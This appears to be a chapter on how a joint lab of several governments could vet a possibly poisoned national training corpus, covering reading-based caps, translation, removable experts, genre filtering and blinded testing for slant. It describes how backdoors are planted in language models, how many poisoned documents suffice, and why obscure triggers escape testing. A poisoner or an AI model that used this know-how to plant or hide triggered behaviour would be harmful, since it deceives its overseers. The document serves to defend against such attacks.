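A model's performance in a language seems to depend more on the amount of text in that language than on the language's share of the corpus. When Foroutan and colleagues kept the amount of non-English text fixed and added English until it made up 60% of the total, the model did about as well in the other languages. The lab could therefore add text from elsewhere to bring State M's share of the corpus below a cap, with little loss of performance in State M's language. But this would give little protection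 against poisoning, since extra English text would not weaken a backdoor, or a slant in State M's language.

A language cap is also unfair to single-state languages. An English-speaking government would never come close to the limit, because so many other people write in English, but State M would exceed it through no fault of its own. The choice of sampling weights raises a similar problem. Chung and colleagues ask whether a model should treat languages equally or speakers equally. If one language has five million speakers and another has 500 million, treating languages equally gives them the same weight, while treating speakers equally gives the smaller one a hundredth as much. Small members will favour equal weight for languages, but that choice repeats their text most, which makes any poison in it more effective.

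### A fixed cap or one tied to reading

The members could fix a cap in advance, such as 1% of the corpus for each contributor. This is easy to check, and nobody can change it by delaying the review. But the same cap would apply to a million documents whether thousands of outsiders can read them or only six.

The alternative is to let the cap rise as outside readers examine more of the text. Suppose they read *n* random documents, would notice a poisoned one with probability *q*, and find none. The lab can then be about 95% confident that the poisoned share is below 3/(*qn*). If it trains on *N* documents drawn at random from the delivery, it should expect fewer than 3*N*/(*qn*) of them to be poisoned. To keep that number below 100, which was too few in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, it needs

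*N* ≤ 100*qn*/3

If readers notice 60% of the poison, the lab can use 20 documents for every one they read. The table is based on one reader per document, five minutes per reading, and each document appearing once in training.

| Random documents read | Hours of reading | Documents the lab may use | Share of State M's delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 250 | 60,000 | 0.6% |
| 12,000 | 1,000 | 240,000 | 2.4% |
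| 50,000 | 4,167 | 1,000,000 | 10% |
| 500,000 | 41,667 | 10,000,000 | 100% |

The six readers have about 4,800 hours in a six-month review, enough to justify using about a tenth of the delivery if they did almost nothing else. Justifying all of it would take them more than four years of reading. If the model saw each document 2.5 times and each viewing counted fully, the lab would have to divide the number of documents by 2.5.

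This ratio is stricter than it needs to be in one respect, because it leaves out the AI agents' searches. It could also be too lenient, since the threshold of 100 comes from a harmless backdoor in models with at most 13 billion parameters. The ratio also covers only backdoors. Reading more of State M's newspapers does not make them less slanted, so the lab would still need independent text.

Tying the cap to how much text outside readers check gives State M a reason to help, because each additional reader would let more of its text into the model. It could open its archives to foreign scholars and stop harassing emigrants' relatives. Its rivals would have the opposite incentive and might refuse visas to readers or block money for their salaries. The lab should therefore pay the readers from a common budget and publish the hours they work.

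State M would object that nobody reads one in 20 of the English documents. The lab could reply that most English text comes from thousands of unrelated publishers, while State M's comes from one government. To be consistent, the lab would have to apply the ratio to any large collection supplied by a single government, including the national archive of an English-speaking member. A member that delivered 100 million documents would need outsiders to read five million of them, so large members would probably want a looser ratio.

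A reasonable compromise would be to guarantee each language a small allowance and make the rest depend on how much of the text has been read. For the allowance, the lab might draw 500,000 documents at random after the agents had searched the whole delivery. If State M had planted 250 documents in the 10 million and the agents had missed them all, the allowance would contain about 12 of them. If it had planted 2,500, the allowance would contain about 125, which might be enough for a backdoor. The other members would accept that risk so that State M's citizens had a model that could write their language. Later versions could use more of the text as the reading progressed.

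## What to do with a corpus that cannot be cleared

After six months of reading, State M's contribution may still be uncleared, meaning the review has neither found it poisoned nor given the members good grounds to accept it. This is likely because the readers see at most 0.3% of the documents and will disagree about some of them. The lab has four choices between refusing the text and accepting it without conditions, and it can combine them.

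| Choice | Against a backdoor | Against a slant | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on a translation | Useful if the trigger looks odd, otherwise uncertain | Weak | The model learns little of the language |
| Keep the text in a removable part of the model | Limits who is exposed, and the lab can delete the part later | The same | More complicated training and a model that is dearer to run |
| Admit some genres or periods | Good where the lab has an independent copy to compare | Good if political writing stays out | Gaps in the model's vocabulary and knowledge |
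| Admit everything and test the model | Weak | Fairly good | The lab finds any harm only after paying for the training |

### Training on a translation

The lab already has an English translation of the whole corpus from the review, so it could train on that instead of the originals. Like the paraphrasing model in the earlier rewriting experiment, a translator would probably lose many odd-looking triggers but keep most false claims.

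Translating the corpus might also create a new trigger. A translation system will often translate the same line of a folk song the same way each time, so the English version could end up in front of the faulty code in hundreds of documents. Translation would leave the code unchanged. The lab could reduce this risk by removing code from documents where it doesn't belong and by randomly choosing one of several translators for each document.

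Translation could also spread a slant to more people. False claims in State M's language would probably stay mostly in that language, but in English they would reach nearly every user. English has far more text to counteract them on most subjects, though perhaps not on State M's land reform.

The main objection is that State M's citizens would gain very little. The model would not learn to write their language from English text, and most of what it learned about their courts and dams would be available only in English, because facts carry over poorly between languages.

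The lab could translate the English back into State M's language, but software is worse at writing small languages than at reading them. For *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026), Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash translate 1,000 English training examples into eight languages, and native speakers checked a tenth of each set. They judged 17% of the Irish translations inaccurate and another 26% only partly accurate. In each of the other languages, at most 2% were inaccurate, but 39% of the Tagalog translations were only partly accurate. After training on the Irish examples, the Gemma and Qwen models got better at predicting Irish text, while the Llama models got worse.

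A lab could reasonably use translations for limited purposes, such as teaching the model State M's laws and place names, but translations are a poor substitute for the corpus.

### Keeping the corpus in a removable part

In an ordinary model, every document in the training data can affect every weight, so nobody can later take out what one contributor put in. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) that avoids this by training a separate part on each contributor's text.

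The design is a mixture of experts. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer has an attention part, which lets a token draw on the tokens around it, and a feedforward part, which then processes each token separately. A mixture of experts has several feedforward parts in each layer, called experts, and a router that chooses which of them to use for each token. Developers normally train all the experts and the router together. Shi and colleagues trained them separately, in four steps:

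1. They trained an ordinary model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of public text. Its feedforward parts became the public expert.
2. For each contributor, they made a copy of this model and added a second expert, which started out identical to the public one. They froze the public expert and the attention parts so that training could not change them, then trained the new expert on 50 billion tokens of the contributor's text.
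3. During the same training, the new expert learned a routing vector, a list of numbers that represents the kind of text it handles. Its starting value was an average over sample documents.
4. They put all the experts into one model and stacked their routing vectors to form the router. This needed no further training.

When the finished model processes a token, represented by a list of numbers *x*, each layer computes

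output = *w*<sub>1</sub>*M*<sub>1</sub>(*x*) + *w*<sub>2</sub>*M*<sub>2</sub>(*x*) + …

Here *M<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) is the output of expert *i*, and its weight *w<sub>i</sub>* increases the more closely *x* matches that expert's routing vector. The model uses only the four experts that match best. To remove a contributor, the lab deletes its expert and its routing vector.

#### How well it worked

The full model had a public expert and seven others, for news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts. It averaged 52.4 on 31 tests, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone and 47.6 for the best earlier method of combining separately trained models.

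Shi and colleagues also compared a smaller, four-expert version of the design with a mixture of experts trained jointly on the combined data. The separately trained version averaged 47.8. The jointly trained one averaged 46.3 with the same amount of computing, which was enough for only half the data, and 51.5 with all the data and twice the computing. Separate training therefore lowers the score somewhat, but much less than leaving the data out does.

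When the team removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and hardly changed on unrelated tests.

#### Whether removal is complete

Deleting the expert trained on a contributor's text removes everything the model learned from that text, provided nobody has trained the other parts with that expert attached. The other experts were not trained on the text, and the shared parts were frozen. In a jointly trained mixture of experts, the other parts would have adjusted to the expert during training, and deleting it would not reverse that.

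A joint lab could easily break this guarantee by accident. Shi and colleagues describe an optional last step that adjusts all the routing vectors together, using public text that resembles each contributor's. Skipping it lowered the average score only from 52.4 to 51.3, so a cautious lab should skip it. Post-training is a bigger risk. If the lab turned the combined model into an assistant with State M's expert attached, the shared parts could learn from whatever that expert contributed. The lab should post-train the shared parts first, freeze them, and then train State M's expert.

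#### What would differ in a joint lab

The design was originally meant to let hospitals and companies contribute to a model without handing over their data. State M might want to train its own expert in the same way, but then nobody could review the text, and the lab could not recover it from the expert. Shi and colleagues tried to extract 10,000 documents from their model and got close copies of 0.7%. The lab should insist on receiving the corpus and training the expert itself.

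An expert trained only on State M's text would also have no other text to offset a slant, so the lab should mix in whatever independent writing it has in the language. Shi and colleagues divided their data by type of text, not by language, and a new language may be harder to add when the attention layers are frozen, unless the shared parts of the model were already trained on some of it.

Any backdoors in State M's expert work while the expert is loaded. The router chooses experts token by token, so a few words in State M's language could bring its expert into an English conversation. The lab should override the router and load the expert only for people who choose to use the model in State M's language. That would protect most users in other member states, but not those who speak State M's language.

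### Admitting some genres or periods

A slant is usually stronger on some subjects than others. Propastop's *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026) summarizes a NATO research centre's study of Latvia's October election. The researchers asked four AI services 54 questions in Latvian, Russian and English. The services cited sources linked to hostile states most often on history, language policy and minority rights. Up to 80% of answers on whether Latvia discriminates against Russian speakers cited such a source. The study measured web citations, not training data, but official phrases in Chinese training text were similarly concentrated around leaders and political institutions.

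Leaving out political writing would therefore remove much of a slant while losing fairly little text. It would not stop a backdoor, which could just as well be in a weather report. To guard against backdoors, the lab needs something to compare the documents with. The table ranks types of text roughly by how easy they would be to check. The order is a judgement and could differ for a real country.

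| Type of text | How the lab could check it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign novels and textbooks in translation | Compare them with the originals | A censor's cuts, though the comparison should reveal these |
| Newspapers and schoolbooks that foreign libraries also hold | Have software compare the two copies | The government's slant is in both |
| Laws and treaties | Compare them with copies published abroad | Little, but the language is stiff |
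| Weather reports and sports results | Have software flag anything that departs from the usual pattern | Little, but they teach the model few words |
| Court judgments | Outside readers know the standard form | Political trials, and few copies abroad |
| Recent newspapers | Outside readers only | Slant, omissions and planted text |
| Readers' comments | Only readers who know the dialect | Anyone could have written them, and translation handles them worst |

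Using only text dated before a cut-off can also help, as it can with web pages. But someone could have altered the files since, so an old date is reassuring only if the lab also has an old copy. If State M's press was freer in some decades, the lab could take more text from those decades.

The lab should wait until State M has delivered everything before announcing which genres it will accept. Otherwise, someone could put poisoned documents in whichever accepted genres are easiest to poison.

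A model trained on laws, old newspapers and translated novels would be formal and out of date. Those texts might not contain the ordinary word for a phone charger, or show how people in State M argue about politics. Leaving out all recent political text could also make some answers worse. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a small study of chatbots that cite Kremlin-linked websites, found little evidence that Russia had manipulated the chatbots, and suggests that such citations can instead result from a lack of credible text on the subject. If the lab leaves out State M's political newspapers, it should look for other writing on the same events, or the shared model may draw on even worse sources.

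### Testing the finished model

The lab could instead train on the corpus and check the model's answers for harm. Testing is good at detecting a slant because ordinary questions bring it out.

#### Matched questions

The lab can ask the same questions in State M's language and in English, as in the two-language comparison of Chinese and English answers, and see which answers favour State M's government. The Latvian study shows why it should use more than two languages. The services cited sources linked to hostile states in 34.6% of Russian answers, 9.8% of English ones and 4% of Latvian ones. Russian's status as a minority language could not have been the reason, because in a similar study of Sweden's election the figure was 20.9% in Russian and below 1% in Arabic and Somali, which are also minority languages. A joint lab could include two or three languages with no connection to State M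 to rule out such explanations.

It should also turn off web search. In the Latvian study, 57.5% of Gemini's Russian answers cited a source linked to a hostile state, compared with 16.8% of those from OpenAI's search service. Propastop attributes part of the gap to how companies design their search systems, which is separate from the training corpus.

Checking facts is not enough, because a model can be accurate and still slanted. Most of the checkable answers in the Latvian study were accurate, even when they cited propaganda outlets. *Propaganda Signals in LLMs* (Shabat, Guy and Radinsky, 2026) found that models can look neutral on conventional tests and still have consistent leanings about the war in Ukraine. A model could give the correct date for the events in the Lower Valley and still call them a reunification.

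#### Blinded readers

Software can score thousands of answers, but its scores need checking in a small language. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) show how far such scores can mislead. They further trained a small model on harmless instructions in English, Korean and Chinese, then gave it 291 harmful requests in each language. An automatic judge flagged 5.2% of the Korean answers as unsafe before the training and 17.9% after it, but detected no change in English.

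Native Korean speakers from outside the team then read some of the answers without knowing which model had produced them. In the training run they checked, the automatic judge had measured a rise of 14.1 percentage points. Three outside readers found rises of 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 points, so the damage was real but smaller than the automatic judge had measured. One author, also reading blind, found no rise. The automatic judge had apparently reacted partly to the trained model's style, since the share of answers to harmless questions that it flagged also rose by 5.5 points.

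State M's language would probably be harder for an automatic judge than Korean. The judge in this study agreed with human labels 80% of the time in Korean and less often in Swahili. The three alternatives did worse in Korean.

A joint lab could copy the method. Its readers would see answers from two models, one trained with State M's text and one without, in random order. Nearly all of the rise that one Korean reader found came from the 53 requests on which the software's verdict had changed, so the lab's readers could judge every case where the verdict changes and only a sample of the others. If three people each judged 600 answers at two minutes an answer, the work would take 60 hours in total.

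The model trained without State M's text will write the language badly, so readers will soon guess which model wrote which answers. Translating both sets of answers into English would hide some of the difference. A better comparison would use two models trained on plenty of text in the language, for example one trained on the documents that reviewers had cleared and one trained on the full corpus.

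#### A public test of resistance to propaganda

In June 2026 Estonia's government-sponsored language institute released a benchmark that ranks AI models by how well they resist Russian propaganda. According to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?*, the benchmark tested 60 models, without web search, on 75 questions in three languages. The questions covered 14 propaganda narratives in neutral, biased and manipulative wordings. A Claude model scored each answer from 1 to 5, where 1 meant the answer repeated Russian talking points. Experts from Propastop, a volunteer group that tracks disinformation, validated the scoring.

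BNN's *Pētījums* (2026) reports that models showed weaknesses only when the questions were loaded or asked for biased content, which in some cases nearly doubled the chance of a propaganda-style answer. The best models gave similar answers in Estonian, English and Russian. Among weaker models, the difference between languages reached 15%, and the cheaper and open models did noticeably worse in Russian. A joint lab that asked only neutral questions in English could therefore miss most of a model's slant.

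Anthropic's Claude models took the top places in a test that a Claude model scored. The ranking may be accurate, and the experts' checks help, but a lab should use a judge from a different developer than the model it is testing.

State M would have a more basic objection to such a test, which is that in a joint lab the choice of topics would decide which member's text looked suspicious. Ars Technica's *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026) describes the benchmark as measuring whether models avoid taking positions on topics that Russia uses in its strategic narratives. Estonia may reasonably choose those topics for its own purposes, but if the neighbouring state wrote the joint lab's questions about the Lower Valley, State M's newspapers would be bound to fail. The lab could have State M and its neighbour each write half of the questions, including loaded ones, and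 publish them all with the scores. The Institute of the Estonian Language's *Keelemudelite mõõdupuu* ("yardstick for language models") sets a good example by publishing the source data for its leaderboard.

#### Why a backdoor can pass every test

None of these tests would reveal a backdoor unless a question contained the trigger. Suppose the trigger is a run of four words from a vocabulary of 5,000. There are 5,000<sup>4</sup>, or about 600 trillion, such runs. A million test questions with 20 runs each would cover at most 20 million of them. Because real sentences are not random, the questions are more likely to contain a trigger that is a common phrase, but hardly more likely to contain an obscure one, such as a line from a forgotten song.

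The lab has an advantage over an ordinary tester because it holds the text in which the trigger must appear. If a backdoor needs at least 100 poisoned documents, software can list the phrases that occur in 100 or more documents and are rare elsewhere. The lab can then add each phrase to a test prompt, such as a request for code, and see whether the answer changes. The list could run to millions of phrases, but a group of governments could afford to test them. This method would find only fixed phrases, so it would miss a trigger such as a style of writing, or two ordinary words that have to appear in the same request.

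#### When harmless text changes a model

Testing can also raise false alarms. Hawkins and colleagues translated their 1,000 harmless examples and used each language's set to train six small models from three families. They repeated this with different settings, which gave them 357 models to test with 440 harmful requests. The table shows the share of English requests that three of the models answered.

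| Model | Before training | After English examples | After Portuguese examples | After Hindi examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 30.2% | 65.5% | 72.0% | 76.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 34.5% | 38.4% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 83.2% | 69.8% | 72.5% | 36.5% |

The examples had the same harmless content in every language. But after training on the Hindi set, Gemma answered far more harmful requests and Qwen answered far fewer, though Qwen may have been getting worse in general. Results also depended on the language of the request. After the Hindi training, Llama answered more harmful requests in English but fewer in Hindi. A larger Gemma model hardly changed after training on the English examples, but after training on the Portuguese ones it answered four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese.

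The safety of a model's Korean answers can change even without any Korean training data. When Nikkumbh and colleagues left out the Korean examples, the automatic judge still flagged about 18% of the Korean answers.

A similar change in the shared model would therefore not prove poisoning. The lab would need to compare the shared model with one trained on similar but harmless text. Both studies gave further training to small assistants that were already finished, so a large model pretrained on State M's text might change much less. Whatever the cause, the lab would still have to repair the model. Nikkumbh and colleagues reduced the rise in Korean by mixing a few dozen of the original model's own refusals into the training data, but the model then also refused more harmless requests.

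### A decision for State M

Suppose the review of State M's corpus ends with conflicting results. A search for repeated text found the folk song and its faulty code in 301 documents, all from a set of 600,000 parliamentary papers that one contractor scanned. The readers found no other apparent backdoor, but the AI agents flagged only 60 of the 100 test passages that the lab planted. The two readers from the neighbouring state flagged 40% of the newspaper articles about the Lower Valley, while the three emigrants flagged 12%. State M blames the contractor. The neighbour wants the lab to reject the whole corpus, and two small members, whose own languages are next for review, want it to accept everything else.

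The lab should first remove all 600,000 parliamentary papers, not just the 301. Whoever planted the song had access to the whole set and may have planted other things that the agents missed. State M can send new scans, and the lab can check a sample against copies in foreign libraries. State M will say that it is losing its parliamentary record because of one contractor's crime, while the neighbour will say that a government caught with one backdoor should not get a second chance.

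The members had promised each language an allowance of 500,000 documents in the shared training text. The lab had planned to draw these at random, but after finding the song it should use documents it can match with independent copies, such as old newspapers, laws and translated novels. It can add about two million documents from emigrant newspapers. Together these come to about 1.3 billion tokens, enough to give the shared parts of the model a basic knowledge of the language. State M could object that foreigners and exiles now supply most of the text used to train the shared parts in its language, but the lab's answer is that State M's own text comes next.

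The lab should train a removable expert on the remaining 8.9 million documents, as the last stage of training and with everything else frozen. During this stage, the lab would limit copies of the sentence about the Lower Valley, add independent accounts of the famine, and show no document more than 2.5 times. A few of the 8.9 million documents may well be poisoned, and the expert could learn a backdoor from them. To limit the damage, the lab should load the expert only for conversations in State M's language, and never when the model is operating a computer or writing code, since faulty code was the one harm that someone had demonstrably tried to cause.

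State M's strongest objection is that its programmers would get a worse tool than everyone else, and that other governments could threaten to switch off its language during a quarrel. The members could meet part of this objection by agreeing that only the neutral adjudicator may order the expert's removal, on written evidence about the expert itself, and by treating every government's uncleared text in the same way. The small members would want that promise too, since their own corpora might be put in removable experts. Some members may also complain about the expense, because a model with several experts working at once needs more computing for each answer.

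Before release, the lab should compare the model's answers with the expert on and off, using the questions that State M and its neighbour wrote. Blinded readers with different ties should assess the answers. The members should agree beforehand on how large a shift they will tolerate. If the answers about the valley shift too far, the lab can retrain the expert on fewer newspapers, which takes much less compute than retraining the whole model.

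The neighbour will still object that its minority who speak State M's language will hear State M's account of the valley from a model that the neighbour's taxes helped to build. It could leave the expert out of its domestic version, but those citizens would then get a model that writes their language badly. The lab should leave that choice to each member and publish the test results so that the people affected can see how their model performed.

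As readers clear more documents, the lab can move them from the expert's training data into the shared training text for later versions of the model. If someone instead finds another trigger, the adjudicator can have the expert switched off the same day, but only if the lab runs the model on its own computers. The lab cannot make members delete copies they have downloaded, so it should keep the expert on its own machines at least until the first few years of testing are over.
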